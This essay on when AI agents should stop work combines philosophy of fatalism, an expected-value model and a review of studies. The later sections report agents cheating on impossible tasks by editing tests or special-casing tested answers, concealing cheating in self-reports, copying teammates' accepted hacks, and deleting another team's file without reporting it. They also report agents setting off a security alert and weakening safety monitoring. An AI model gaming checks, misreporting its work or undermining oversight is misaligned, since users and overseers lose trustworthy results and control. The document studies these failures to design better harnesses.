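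The constraint is harder to apply when the only harm is waste. The nervous flyer would save money by not buying a ticket, but the value of the trip already outweighed its price, so under White's rule it seems she should buy a ticket that she won't use. She could answer that she wants to avoid wasting money, and that the money wouldn't be wasted if she took the trip. But then the dieter could likewise say that he wants to avoid giving up pizza for nothing. An AI agent that will abandon a repair mostly wastes computing time, and its operators can reasonably decide not to start the run, though it would be better to stop the agent from abandoning the repair.

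Planning for failure can also make failure more likely. White gives the example of Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps her nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again and a new pack would cost $10. Having cigarettes nearby makes it harder to quit. Engineers would make a similar mistake if they gave an agent a small budget because it usually stops early. The agent would then have to stop early.

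Hieronymi distinguishes between an outcome being certain and its being "impervious to your efforts", which the lazy argument treats as the same. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing you do can affect that chance. The outcome is uncertain but impervious to your efforts, so you should take what she calls the "fatalistic attitude" and plan around it instead of trying to change it.

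An outcome can also be certain without being impervious to your choices. You might still be deciding whether to adopt a child when a friend who knows you well says that you will. If you trust your friend, you are certain of the outcome only because you are certain of what you will decide, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that deciding is pointless. An agent makes this mistake if it calls a run "bound to fail" when the run will fail only because the agent is going to stop.

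Hieronymi thinks that people who predict they will choose badly should usually find a way to prevent it. Ulysses tied himself to the mast, and Procrastinate could make a bet that she would lose if she didn't finish the review. If nothing like that is available, Hieronymi thinks Procrastinate should decline, because relying on willpower would be irresponsible when the student would suffer if she failed. For an AI agent, a harness that sends it back to work when it stops too soon could serve the same purpose as the mast.

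### What would another hour achieve?

Procrastinate forecasts her own behaviour, but an agent more often needs to judge whether the task itself is worth more effort. Suppose that success adds 100 to the total value and each hour of work subtracts 5. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the task is solvable. If it is, each hour has a 20% chance of solving it, however many hours have already failed.

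Each failed hour is evidence that the task can't be solved. A solvable task survives the first hour unsolved with probability 0.8, and an unsolvable one always does. After one failure, the chance that the task is solvable is therefore

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.88 = 0.545.

After n failures, the 0.8 in this formula becomes 0.8 to the power n. If p is the updated chance that the task is solvable, another hour is worth 0.2 × p × 100 = 20p on average, which is more than the cost of 5 as long as p is above 0.25.

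| Failed hours so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next hour solves it | Average gain from the next hour, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 10.9% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 9.8% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 43.4% | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 38.1% | 7.6% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 33.0% | 6.6% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 23.9% | 4.8% | −0.2 |

The agent should therefore stop after seven failed hours. It needs to look only one hour ahead, because failures can only lower the chance that the task is solvable. If the next hour isn't worthwhile, no later hour will be either.

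An agent might stop after two failures because "this run is failing". That forecast is reasonable, since even if the agent followed the best rule from that point, it would have only about a 33% chance of solving the task. But the next hour is worth 9.8 on average and costs 5, so the agent should keep working. It made a fatalist inference if it stopped because it thought its chance of success was 33% whether or not it worked, or a mistaken forecast if it thought two failures showed the task was nearly impossible.

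The next table compares agents that give up at different points.

| Failed hours before giving up | Chance of solving the task | Average hours worked | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| 7 | 47% | 5.2 | 21.6 |
| 15 | 58% | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 23 | 60% | 12.2 | −1.3 |

Even an agent that follows the best rule fails slightly more often than it succeeds, so it is right to start the task despite knowing that it will probably fail. An agent that began 90% sure that the task was solvable would, by the same reasoning, keep working for up to 15 hours. It would lose about as much from this overconfidence as from quitting after two hours. An agent prepared to work for 23 hours would do worse on average than one that never started.

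In this example, the agent doesn't need to predict its own behaviour. The third hour is worth working even if the agent will quit after the fourth, because each hour has its own chance of success. Procrastinate's case is different, because agreeing to write the review does no good unless she later writes it. An agent's expectation that it will quit matters when the early steps are useful only if the later ones follow.

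A real agent won't know these probabilities exactly, though its developers could estimate them from earlier runs on similar tasks. Some failures also reveal more than others about the chance of success. A missing permission could justify stopping after a minute, while an error message that reveals the cause of a bug could make success more likely. The calculation also counts only the machine time lost in a failed hour, but agents can damage work they have already done, as some of the terminal agents trained on the longest records did.

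### When an agent won't accept failure

When a task can't be done honestly, an agent should say so. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) checked whether models do this by changing the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests and not to modify the tests. No honest solution could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated.

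Some of the tasks involved fixing bugs in real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when one expected answer in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles when one expected answer was wrong. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions, and others wrote code that gave a special answer when it was being tested.

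Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task flag it for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks, but Zhong and colleagues recommend it anyway.

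This suggests that much of the cheating came from how the harness handled failure. In the main experiment, the harness gave agents feedback on their failed submissions and required them to complete a fixed number of turns, so they had no simple way to stop and report the problem. Removing the option to stop can get more work out of an agent on a possible task, as in PaperBench, but it can encourage cheating on an impossible one.

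The wording of the instructions also affected how often the models cheated. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one set of instructions but only 1% with a stricter set that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. With the stricter instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. They helped less on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

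Some results fit the idea that these agents cheat out of desperation when honest attempts have failed. For example, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across the models on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks from 33% to 38%. But more submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat, and the feedback may help it work out how. A better test would change whatever inside the model corresponds to desperation, keep the task and the number of attempts the same, and see whether the cheating rate changed.

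Agents also cheat for reasons that have little to do with repeated failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. A promise of acceptance or a teammate's example can therefore be enough to lead an agent to cheat, though neither result rules out desperation in other cases.

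Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. On ordinary tasks in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can't show whether models have improved since ImpossibleBench, because ordinary tasks have honest solutions, which should make it easier for most agents to be honest.

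The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models during tests of their hacking skills. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. One test was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model taking it kept looking for a way around the problem and went so far outside the task that it set off a security alert. In October 2026, OpenAI said that over-persistence might explain two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

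An agent that persists too long may be no more hopeful than one that quits. It may have correctly concluded that honest work will fail, then looked for another way to make the tests pass. Such an agent needs to treat an honest report of failure as an acceptable way to finish. Raising its estimate of its chances or telling it never to give up wouldn't fix the problem.

### What a good stop looks like

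An agent that stops should report accurately what it tried, what happened and what remains. If the coding agent can't pass its last nine tests because it isn't allowed to contact the bank's server, its final message should say so and list any changes it has made but not tested. Someone with access to the server could then finish the job without repeating the agent's work.

The flag in ImpossibleBench gives agents an honest way to stop, but the user can't learn from a flag alone what the agent has done, which can matter as much as whether it succeeded. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

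The agent's report should also be checked. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. So the harness should compare the final message with the trajectory, for example by checking which files the agent changed and rerunning the tests. It should also score an honest report of an impossible task above a false claim of success, or training may teach agents to make the false claim.

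An agent that stops because more work doesn't seem worthwhile should include the estimates behind that decision in its report. In the hourly example, it could report that seven hours of work had failed, that the task now had about a 24% chance of being solvable, and that another hour had about a 5% chance of solving it. The user may value success differently. If success were worth 200 to them instead of 100, another hour would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the task was solvable exceeded 12.5%, and they could send the agent back for up to four more hours.
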